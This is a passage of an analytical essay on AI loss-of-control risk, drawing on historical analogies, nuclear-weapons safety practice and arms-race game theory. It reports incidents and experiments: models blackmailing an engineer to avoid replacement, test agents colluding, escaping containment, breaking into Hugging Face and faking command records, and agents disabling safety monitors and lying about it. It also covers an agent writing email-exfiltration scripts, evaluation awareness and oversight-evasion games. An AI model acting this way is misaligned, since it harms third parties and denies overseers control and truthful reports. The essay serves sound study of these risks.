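The sultans had removed every outside loyalty they could think of. But boys who grow up and train together are likely to become loyal to one another, and the sultans could hardly have prevented this without ruining them as cavalry. The Mamluks may also have felt loyal to the man who bought them rather than to his family. If so, the arrangement would have been weakest when he died. Miller cites no history of the Mamluks, so we can't tell from his account which of these mattered more.

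The Ottoman sultans later raised their Janissaries in a similar way. They took boys from Christian families in the Balkans, made them slaves of the sultan and allowed them no hereditary titles. According to Miller, this produced disciplined infantry for generations. But over time the Janissaries acquired wealth and connections in Istanbul. They mutinied over pay, killed one reforming sultan, Osman II, and blocked the military reforms of another, Selim III, before Mahmud II destroyed the corps in 1826. The upbringing had apparently worked, and a sultan who judged the system by its first few generations would have thought it safe, but the soldiers' later lives gave them interests of their own.

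A ruler can also keep two armed forces, so that each acts as a check on the other. In 2013 Sudan's government turned militias into the Rapid Support Forces, alongside the regular army. Ten years later the two forces went to war for control of the country.

### Miller's analogies and the case against them

Miller collected these cases to show that worries about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental tasks, are not "free-floating fantasies". He lists thirteen ways it could go wrong and gives historical precedents for each. In his section on mercenaries, he argues that a ruler who lets a stronger force occupy his forts and treasury is worse off than if he had never hired it, because the force is now inside his defences. He thinks AI developers could make the same mistake by giving a system control of important infrastructure without fully tying its interests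 to their own.

One reader objected in the comments that Miller leaves out the cases in which societies contained such dangers, pointing out that most governments are not controlled by their national guard. This is a serious gap because Miller's list can show that hired power sometimes turns on its employer, and how, but not how often. His section on mercenaries gives ten examples, including a corporate one, IBM's reliance on Microsoft. Ten failures would be half of all such arrangements if rulers and companies had made only twenty in history, but one in 200 if they had made 2,000.

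Some of Miller's examples also need checking. He acknowledges that he wrote the essay with extensive help from AI, and another reader traced his story about Soviet factories meeting their quotas with huge, useless nails to a 1954 magazine cartoon.

A deeper objection is that soldiers are human. They need food and sleep, they fear death, and most want money and a safe old age, so an employer knows roughly what to offer them and what to threaten them with. During the war with Rome, some mercenary officers slipped out of Lilybaeum, a besieged Carthaginian city in Sicily, and offered to betray it to the Romans. The Carthaginian commander promised the remaining officers lavish gifts, these officers persuaded their men to stay loyal, and the city held. A developer might have no idea what to offer a misaligned AI.

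This objection could make AI look either safer or more dangerous than mercenaries. The rebels against Carthage lost partly because they had human limits. They could barely talk to one another, and Hamilcar could starve them. An advanced AI might have neither weakness. But the rebels fought because they were unpaid and afraid of punishment, and the Mamluks perhaps because they were ambitious. An AI need not have any of these motives. Someone could accept all of Miller's history and still doubt that an AI would ever have a reason to turn on its developer. Studying AI systems would test that doubt better than studying the Mamluks.

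Bargaining was not very reliable between humans either. The mutineers at Tunis raised their demands each time Carthage gave way, and Spendius would not have been safe in peacetime however much Carthage paid. Nobody could bargain with a panicking elephant, but its driver had an advantage over employers of soldiers because the elephant did not know what the chisel was for. The Mamluks could see how their masters controlled them and wait until that control was weak.

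## How an AI system's own goals can endanger its builder

Unlike Carthage, which knew what its mercenaries wanted because they kept asking for their pay, an AI developer may not know its system's goals, because nobody writes them into the system.

### How training can produce the wrong aim

Training an AI system adjusts numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody can change these weights by hand to give the system a particular goal. Developers choose the tasks and the scoring, and the system ends up with whatever goal happens to produce good scores.

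Sometimes the score is a poor stand-in for what the developers want. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. It earned points by collecting the same targets over and over, and never finished the race. Anyone who watched the boat could see the mistake during training. The coin-collecting agent's mistake appeared only when the researchers moved the coin. With a commercial system, a change like that might come after release.

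A wrong aim is not dangerous in itself. The worry, as Uuk and colleagues explain, is that almost any aim gives a system a reason to avoid interference. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which cannot fetch it if someone switches the robot off. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of finishing its task if it keeps running and none if it is off, and there is a 20% chance that someone will shut it down. Its chance of success is:

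0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

If the system disables its off switch first, its chance of completing the task rises to 0.9. The same calculation applies whether the task is making coffee or curing cancer.

The calculation holds if the system can plan this far ahead and nothing in its training discourages it from resisting a shutdown. Developers try to train systems to accept correction, but they have to use the same training method, so they can't be sure whether a system has learned to accept correction in general or only in situations like those in training.

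### The case for extinction, and a reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California take this argument furthest in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They claim that a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction.

1. Training produces aims that only partly match what the developers intended. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to natural selection, which favoured people who had more children and produced people who use contraception.
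2. A superintelligence would have options that it never had in training, so a small mismatch could have large effects.
3. Nearly any aim leaves a use for resources that people need to live. People might also build a rival system, which would be a reason to get rid of them.
4. Developers usually learn from failures, but nobody would be left to learn from this one.

Scher and colleagues, who work at the same institute and broadly share this view, add that the system might kill people deliberately or as a side effect of something else it was doing.

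The claim that training produces unintended aims has a lot of support, but what those aims would lead to is harder to judge. A chatbot that flatters its users is misaligned, but it is not obvious why a much more intelligent version would want to take over the planet. Yudkowsky and Soares could be right that small mismatches grow, but nobody has observed a superintelligence, and their argument doesn't seem to justify their near-certainty. Many researchers are worried but less certain. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task.

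The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to spread through the economy. They think a system's power depends on both its intelligence and what people allow it to do, so companies and regulators could keep control with ordinary precautions such as audits, monitoring and limited permissions, even if the system's aims were imperfect.

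Yudkowsky and Soares would expect a capable enough system to get around such precautions. So the disagreement is partly about how well the precautions work against a system that is trying to evade them. Some evidence on this has emerged since 2025.

### Blackmail in an invented company

In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic published tests of 16 models from several developers. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes the main experiment, in which the researchers put a model in charge of email at a fictional company. From the messages, the model could learn that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The researchers designed the scenario so that the model's only real options were to accept its replacement or attempt blackmail.

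Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the engineer in 96% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more extreme version, a model could cancel an emergency alert and leave a company executive to die. Most of the models were willing to do this when the executive planned to replace them and had goals that conflicted with their own.

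Anthropic called the emergency-alert scenario "extremely contrived" and said it had forced the models to choose between failure and harm. The 96% blackmail rate comes from a situation built to produce blackmail, so it is very weak evidence of how often blackmail would happen in a real office. Some critics doubt this kind of research more broadly. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and others, several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared it with 1970s attempts to teach apes language, when enthusiasts read too much into striking anecdotes.

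The blackmail can also be explained more simply, without assuming that the model had any drive to keep running. Language models learn from a huge amount of human writing, including many thrillers. An email about an affair next to an email about the model's replacement is an obvious thriller plot, and the model may just have continued it. This explanation is not very reassuring, though, because a model that acts out a thriller with access to a real email account would send real threats.

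### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. In each task an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart from one another and off the internet.

The agents found ways to leave each other messages through a shared software service, and then to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, they ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, so OpenAI was also a victim of its own system. Its security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company connected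 the agents to the attack the next day.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

The trouble seems to have begun with tasks that the agents could not do. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from this group. Some of these tasks were impossible because the specified flaw did not lead to the flag. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing the test and concluded that the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. So they looked for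 ways to fool the scorer, and many went into Hugging Face to find out how the scorer worked.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have handed in their flags and received full marks, and the attack did not raise their scores.

An agent writes out its reasoning as it works, and this text is the main evidence of its motives. The investigators had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

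| Motive in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and what an agent writes may not fully reflect what drives its behaviour. But people at Hugging Face came to a similar view. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's own report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

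Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. A few refused to take part, and one called it "clearly unethical". But of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. The investigators found no agent that tried to tell a human.

OpenAI blames four behaviors: cheating for reward, persisting with tasks that looked impossible, communicating without permission, and taking on goals from other agents. It found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common during one of the model's training runs, and that training had reinforced them. Only OpenAI's own account supports this part of the explanation, because the scope it had agreed with the investigators did not cover the causes in training. The investigators also admitted that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders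 in future affected some of their decisions about the report, though they stand by its conclusions.

### The British tests

Later that month, AISI, which tests AI models for the British government, had an incident of its own. It had given agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

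In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but says that several cases came close to causing harm.

Seventeen of the out-of-bounds actions came from nine of the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%), and two came from one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). These rates are a weak basis for comparing the models, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions in public, and later agents found and used them.

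The agents did not have to escape from anything. AISI had given them internet access on purpose and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the permitted scope. That can't be the whole explanation, since agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. AISI is still unsure how far they took the real people to be part of the exercise. (Whether systems behave differently when they notice a test is a problem for safety testing generally.)

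### Score, instruction or goal?

A system can harm its developer because it is trying to maximize a score or finish a task, because it has misread an instruction, or because it has a lasting goal of its own. The damage may be the same in each case, but the remedies differ. Better scoring should help with the first problem, and clearer wording with the second. Neither would do much about a lasting goal, because the system could follow instructions and earn good scores for as long as doing so served that goal.

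In one case OpenAI disclosed later, an agent seems to have misread an instruction. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors*, someone had told the agent not to send messages on the company's chat system. On 3 October 2026, while repairing a testing system, the agent took this as permission to switch off safety alerts to the security team. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer it had not. OpenAI does not know whether the agents were overzealous or tend to avoid monitoring. Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, quotes the company as having no "satisfying explanation" yet.

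On 18 November OpenAI disclosed another case, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI suspects, but is not certain, that the behaviour was a side effect of training the model to resist malicious instructions hidden in material it reads.

| Case | Likeliest explanation |
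|---|---|
| Blackmail experiment, 2025 | Unclear, since the researchers supplied both the threat and the opportunity |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Pursuit of a test score, partly on behalf of other agents |
| AISI, July 2026 | Pursuit of the task, with faulty instructions in some runs |
| Alerts switched off, 3 October 2026 | A misread instruction |
| Monitor removed, 6 October 2026 | Unknown |
| Email scripts, disclosed November 2026 | Unknown, possibly a side effect of training |

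None of these is a clear case of a system with a lasting goal of its own. The closest is the agents' readiness to help one another at Hugging Face. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, which is hard to explain if they were only pursuing their own scores. OpenAI thinks the communication grew out of training in which agents were supposed to work together. If so, the agents had learned to cooperate, much as the coin agent had learned a route, and then cooperated where nobody wanted them to.

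The evidence only partly supported the argument about resources and shutdown. As the argument predicts, two-thirds of the agents in the sample wanted access or login details that might be useful for something. But some of them agreed to experiments that could end their own runs, and the experiments did end them. This is consistent with the theory if the agents' aim was the group's success, since an agent then has no reason to preserve itself. It would be unexpected if these systems had an instinct for survival.

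People still disagree about what the attack means, even after the investigation. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that to her it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months earlier. She thinks that within six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, which could then influence the training of later models. One reader replied that the agents might simply have been trying very hard to complete the task, and that hiding information and influencing the evaluator helped them do it.

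The reader's explanation fits the evidence better, but even if it is right, part of Cotra's worry remains. An agent that wants a high score has a reason to take control of whatever awards the score, and at OpenAI what awarded the score was part of the developer's own system. The idea that such an agent would run a hidden operation for months is much more speculative. Cotra herself says these agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky.

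The incident also partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. OpenAI had run the test without the protections it uses in its products. When it later added the instructions and software that surround its public chatbot, the tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100. But the slow spread of a technology through the economy gave no protection, because the agents did the damage inside the developer's laboratory before any customer had used the model.

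Russell, who takes the more alarmed view, said in November that OpenAI had lost control of "a big chunk" of its computing infrastructure. This is only partly right if loss of control means that nobody can correct a system or shut it down. For most of July, the people in charge did not know that the agents needed to be stopped, but OpenAI could stop them once it understood what they were doing.

### What sets this danger apart

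Greater ability can make an AI system more dangerous to its builder, whereas a better gas shell was safer for the gunners, and a better safety switch did not make a warhead more able to get around it. OpenAI says that its models' ways of cheating have become more complex as the models have become more capable. Greater ability may also reduce the danger, since a more capable system should be less likely to misunderstand what people ask of it, but the October disclosures suggest that this has not yet solved the problem.

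An AI system can also adapt to countermeasures, as germs do, but without needing many generations. In early July OpenAI blocked one of the routes its agents had used and rebuilt the shared service, which wiped the agents' messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found new routes and set up another message board. The new agents probably worked out similar answers because they had the same abilities and met the same obstacles, not because a plan had survived the repair. Closing one route therefore did not remove the cause.

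An AI system may help to hide the danger it poses. In about 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined, an agent had made it look as though it had run one command when it had run another. The examples they found were small tests aimed at the automatic scorer rather than at people, but people would have relied on the same records. Nuclear weapons also had hidden faults, such as the loose nut that sent an arming signal to four bombs, but that fault did not disappear while engineers were inspecting it.

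Some of the concealment was the company's own doing or bad luck. A team at OpenAI had noticed agents using a message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not realise what the agents' use of it meant. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company began publishing reports under a new disclosure system in September, starting with six incidents. A month later it added four more, and rated two of these "critical". *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened.

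Finally, the harm can come before anyone decides to use the system. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Older weapons could also do harm before use, as in the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk and the crash at Goldsboro. But early bomber crews could keep a bomb's core out of it until they needed the bomb. A developer has no equivalent safeguard while training an agent, because training consists of letting the agent act and scoring what it does.

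## Whether weapons-safety methods work on a system with goals

Before anyone exploded an atomic bomb, the Los Alamos physicists calculated whether one could ignite the air. Sandia's engineers later fitted warheads with locks and weak links, and burned the parts to see how they failed. AI developers are now trying versions of these methods on systems that can act to get around them.

### Calculating the risk first

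Max Tegmark, who helped find the gap in the Brookhaven collider's safety case, wants AI companies to calculate the risk of catastrophe, as Arthur Compton supposedly did in 1942. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, defines the "Compton constant" as the probability that a superintelligence will escape human control. The paper calls the Compton story apocryphal and gives his figure as three in 100,000, ten times the number that Pearl Buck printed. PC Gamer reports that Tegmark's own calculation came out at 90%, and quotes him as saying it is not enough for companies to "feel good about it".

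Engels and colleagues estimated how well a weaker AI system could supervise a stronger one. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other, the overseer, tries to stop it. They rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games in eleven. Then they fitted lines showing how skill in each role rises with general ability, and used them to estimate how often the overseer would succeed against a system 400 points more capable overall.

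| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that someone has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The best result in the table, from Debate, is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. Tegmark's 90% may well come from games like the last two, where the overseer fails about nine times in ten. But in Wargames, a third language model made up the story and decided at the end whether the AI had escaped. Engels and colleagues accept that this is far from measuring whether a real system could escape a real company.

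The estimates already assume that the overseer works in whatever number of steps suits it best. A trusted model checks one slightly stronger than itself, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. With five steps that each work 90% of the time:

0.9<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.59

Engels and colleagues concede that real steps may depend on one another. If a model with a hidden aim passes one check, for example, it might deliberately approve a successor that shares the aim.

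They also point out that the danger recurs each time a company has to bring a new system under control. If each occasion carries a 1% risk of losing control, the chance of still being in control falls to half after about 69 years with one occasion a year, or in less than six years with one a month.

The main objection to a Compton constant is that nobody has a theory of trained systems comparable to the physics behind LA-602. In that report, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could make worst-case assumptions about nitrogen and still find that the air would not burn at any temperature. Nobody knows what the worst-case assumptions would be for an AI system. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it is "probably infeasible to mathematically guarantee the real-world safety of an AI system", though it hoped that developers could argue that the probability of catastrophe was below some limit.

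Experts' guesses at the probability of losing control of a superintelligence vary widely. According to Engels and colleagues, Yann LeCun thinks it negligible, Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put it at 10 to 20%, and Geoffrey Hinton thinks it high enough to make loss of control the default outcome. The oversight method that Engels and colleagues model may not be in use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such schemes in production.

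A company would still learn something from the attempt, because it would have to write down its assumptions and other people could criticize them. But a very low number would deserve little trust, according to the formula for flawed arguments.

### Locks that the system can study

A warhead's strong link requires a coded signal, which works as a lock because a fire or short circuit does not search for the right pattern. An AI agent can search, and many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for login details or shared infrastructure.

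Donnell writes that a weapon needs at least three independent safety subsystems, usually two for accidents and one for normal conditions. A figure such as one in a million depends on that independence. Suppose instead that two barriers, each of which fails once in a thousand times, surround an AI agent, and that an agent clever enough to pass the first has an even chance of passing the second:

0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005

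The risk is one in 2,000 instead of one in a million, although each barrier looks just as good when tested by itself.

For a warhead, the one-in-a-thousand failure rate depends on physical conditions, such as how hot aviation fuel burns, that do not change when an engineer improves the barrier. An agent that meets a better barrier may look for another way out, as OpenAI's agents did within a day of the July repair. The failure rate measured before the repair then describes a route that the agents no longer use. Even if the risk were one in a million per attempt, a million independent attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success, and OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in a single test.

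Nuclear engineers did have to plan for people who would look for a way around the lock, such as a thief or a disobedient officer. Donnell gives numerical limits for accidents but describes requirements against deliberate misuse as qualitative. Those qualitative requirements seem a better model for AI than the accident limits. Some researchers already work this way, in what is called AI control. They assume that a system may try to subvert its safeguards and design the safeguards to hold anyway. According to *Comprehension Audits*, developers now apply control techniques to running agents, but nobody has yet shown that these techniques make it safe to deploy a powerful system that may be misaligned.

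OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes having teams of the company's strongest models try to break out of its containment. This is a sensible way to find holes. If the models find none, though, the company has learned only that these models failed in the time they had, and the next model may be better at finding them.

Weak links are harder to copy. Donnell writes that they rely on basic physical properties such as a melting temperature, which is why engineers can predict when they will fail. The closest AI equivalent would be a training run that stops by itself when its supervision fails. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI has proposed pausing a run automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. This might not have helped on 3 October, when an agent switched off the alerts, because there would have been no alert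 to acknowledge. Pausing the run whenever the monitor stopped reporting would be safer. But the monitor would still be software that an agent might be able to reach and alter, whereas an electrical fault cannot change a metal's melting point.

### When a system recognises the test

Sandia did not rely on tests to prove a weapon was safe. Donnell says it is impossible to "test-in" safety, because destructive tests cost too much and no number of them would cover every possible accident. But when the engineers did burn a circuit board, they could assume that a similar board in a weapon would char in much the same way in a crash.

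Developers can't assume this about AI because of evaluation awareness, which is a system's recognition that someone is testing it. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 10% of cases when it takes the situation to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests in ten, the testers will measure:

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

They will report a rate of 1% when the true rate is 10%. More tests of the same kind would only make them more confident in the wrong figure.

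In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI studied whether training could stop models from secretly breaking rules. After experimental training, OpenAI's o3 model took such covert actions in 0.4% of their tests, down from 13%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness of being tested made covert behaviour less common. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use. The models studied are now old, so these figures are better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is today.

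Evaluation awareness can also make behaviour worse. An agent that believes it is in an exercise may do things to real people that it would otherwise avoid. AISI could not rule out this explanation for the agents' attacks on real targets in July.

OpenAI has since suggested that developers track how often models recognise tests and stop a run if the rate passes a set threshold, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The company also wants to hide a model's written reasoning from the automatic graders. If graders marked a model down for writing that it meant to cheat, training might teach it to cheat without saying so. The threshold has a similar weakness, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and those cases are harder to count.

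Tests can also miss a failure because they are too short. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company had trained to work on one problem for a long time. During limited internal use, it failed in ways that the earlier tests had not caught, and the company suspended access to it.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, note that aviation and nuclear power already use them, and Feakins, Habli and Morgan, in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. A developer can make a safety case without a theory of the whole system, but has to state what would have to be true for the system to be safe, which gives a reviewer specific claims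 to challenge.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted they could be as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or reactors, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. The guidelines cover containment, live monitoring and the review of training data. They also recommend storing agents' records in a form that nobody can alter later, which would help against the sort of falsified records that investigators found after the Hugging Face attack.

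The blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the full version is a good list that would put developers far ahead of where they are, but not a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his worries is that it works by listing known dangers and a remedy for each. Sandia's engineers did not need a list of possible accidents because every accident has to get past the same few parts of the weapon. Nobody has found the corresponding few parts of an AI system. Cutting the system off from the internet perhaps comes closest, and by November OpenAI had decided to train its most advanced models with no live internet access.

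Building in that separation before training is much easier than adding it later, as the slow refitting of the nuclear stockpile suggests. This holds whether or not the system has goals.

Nor does the case for independent review. At Sandia, Donnell writes, only the designers have the job of proving that a weapon is safe, and reviewers inside and outside the organisation challenge them aggressively. Under OpenAI's guidelines, IT之家 reports, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist could each veto a training run. These are all executives of the company that wants the run to go ahead. Thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff, and a reviewer whose salary did not depend on OpenAI would be better still. (The company says its safety determinations may now go to an advisory group, with oversight from a committee of its foundation's board.)

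The security researcher Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, thinks OpenAI assumes that its training must go ahead and then tries to minimise incidents. In his view, the company should have to guarantee that it will not interfere with anyone else's systems, and if it can't do that and still train well, that is its own problem.

Thezvi would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. The history of nuclear accidents supports him, since no bomb exploded at Goldsboro but engineers learned a great deal from how far the first one had got towards detonating. A model that fails to break out also still has whatever led it to try. OpenAI wants the managers in charge of a run to be held accountable for its incidents in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to prevent incidents but also to avoid reporting them, and Sagan found that people in the military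 had hidden many mistakes for fear of blame.

An outsider would need a way to check the company's figures. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a later OpenAI proposal that would require companies to prove their safeguards were adequate whenever a model was about to pass an agreed level of capability. OpenAI would set the levels mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published values with internal code, so nobody else can verify them.

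### What developers can do that Sandia could not

In some ways AI should be easier to make safe than a warhead. Checking that a finished weapon will survive a fire often means destroying it, whereas a developer can easily copy a model and run the copies through thousands of trials. Investigators can read what an agent did and much of its reasoning. The developer can then fix a fault by retraining the model or going back to an earlier version. Sandia's new safety design spread slowly through the stockpile, but a software company can replace every copy it runs in days. OpenAI used the failures of its long-running model to write new tests, improve the training and add monitoring, and then restored limited access.

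AI can also help study AI. In the Debate game, better models judged debates better, and stronger debaters were no harder to judge. In Backdoor Code, more capable models produced more working backdoors but hid them no better.

These advantages probably make ordinary faults easier to fix in AI systems than in bombs. But copies share their flaws, so agreement among them is not independent confirmation, and an AI reviewer that came out of the same training may miss the same things. Retraining can create a new fault while removing an old one, as OpenAI suspects happened with the email scripts. The advantages also depend on the developer still controlling the system after it fails. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a developer would still control a superintelligence, and experience with today's models can't settle the matter.

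Progress in aligning one model does not always carry over to the next, either. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told *The Wall Street Journal* that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. It was less honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI found this in internal tests less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, and cancelled the newer model's release. The company still hopes to train later models from the same base.

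## Whether rivals would hold back from an AI that might turn on them

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra without asking its competitors to cancel anything. But it still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, so it gave up far less than it would by forgoing superintelligence. A company or government that feared losing control of a superintelligence might still build one if it thought a rival would otherwise do so first.

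### A race the winner might lose

The case for racing to build superintelligence assumes that the first state to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that anyone who accepts these assumptions, which they don't defend, should be afraid to race.

A rival that expected to end up at another state's mercy might attack that state's AI project before it succeeded. The state could try to keep the project secret, but the data centres would probably be too large to hide. The rival might instead steal the research and keep up, and the state would then have taken the risk without gaining a lead.

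A system able to defeat other countries' armed forces could also defeat its owner's. To get decisively ahead of every other AI, it would have to improve extremely fast, which would leave little time to develop new safeguards. Even if the United States won the AI race and kept the system under control, the few people in charge of it could overpower the rest of the government and end American democracy.

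Katzke and Futerman call this situation a trust dilemma. Each state would prefer that both hold back, and races only if it expects the other to. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (This reads the first number in each cell of their table as the column player's, because the usual order would contradict their text.)

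Suppose a government thinks there is a chance q that its rival will hold back. On average, holding back is worth 10q and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so holding back is better whenever q is above 1/9, or only about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could prevent a race even if they were far from perfect.

Katzke and Futerman's conclusion depends on the payoffs. They take no position on how likely loss of control is, and a government that thought it very unlikely might prefer racing alone to mutual restraint. It would then race even if it were sure its rival would hold back. Katzke and Futerman could answer that the dangers of war and concentrated power would remain even if the AI were easy to control.

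### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues also expect rivals to attack a project of this kind, but they think the threat could keep the peace. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state would have little reason to pursue superintelligence alone because it would expect others to disable its project.

The attacks could start with spies, hackers or blackmailed employees who quietly spoil a training run. If that failed, a rival could launch an open cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the site. Burying the data centre would make construction take three to five times as long, and insiders could still sabotage it. To keep the conflict limited, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to build large data centres away from cities and tell each other what would provoke an attack.

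A state deterred in this way fears its rival rather than its own AI, so this is not self-deterrence. The threat could deter even a leader who was sure his own AI was safe.

It is less clear when a government would carry out the threat. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but a rival may not be able to tell whether a training run will produce superintelligence or just a better chatbot. It might attack a project that would only have produced the chatbot, or wait too long to stop a dangerous one. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

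Secrecy also conflicts with deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training results are hard to predict, which helps saboteurs avoid detection. But sabotage will not deter a government that mistakes it for an ordinary failure, although it may still delay that government's project.

Katzke and Futerman count the same attacks as a reason not to race, because the attacks could lead to a war between nuclear powers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan, which is central to the production of AI chips, more likely to end in war. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the standoff will give governments a reason to accept inspections, and do not want it to last for decades.

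### A halt with inspections

Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium. They argue that armed forces want the abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger it, and that each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

Scher and colleagues design their agreement around this suspicion. It would limit how much computation developers could use to train a system. Inspectors would track AI chips and check what their owners used them for, and governments would ban research that led towards superintelligence. People could keep using current AI systems that are safe. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

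Katzke and Futerman explain why inspections might work better for superintelligence than for AI in general. Military and civilian AI are hard to tell apart, so inspectors would have to look closely at both and might learn military secrets. A superintelligence project would stand out more because it would need the largest data centres. That advantage will shrink if developers learn to spread training over many sites or to train with far fewer chips. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues also argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

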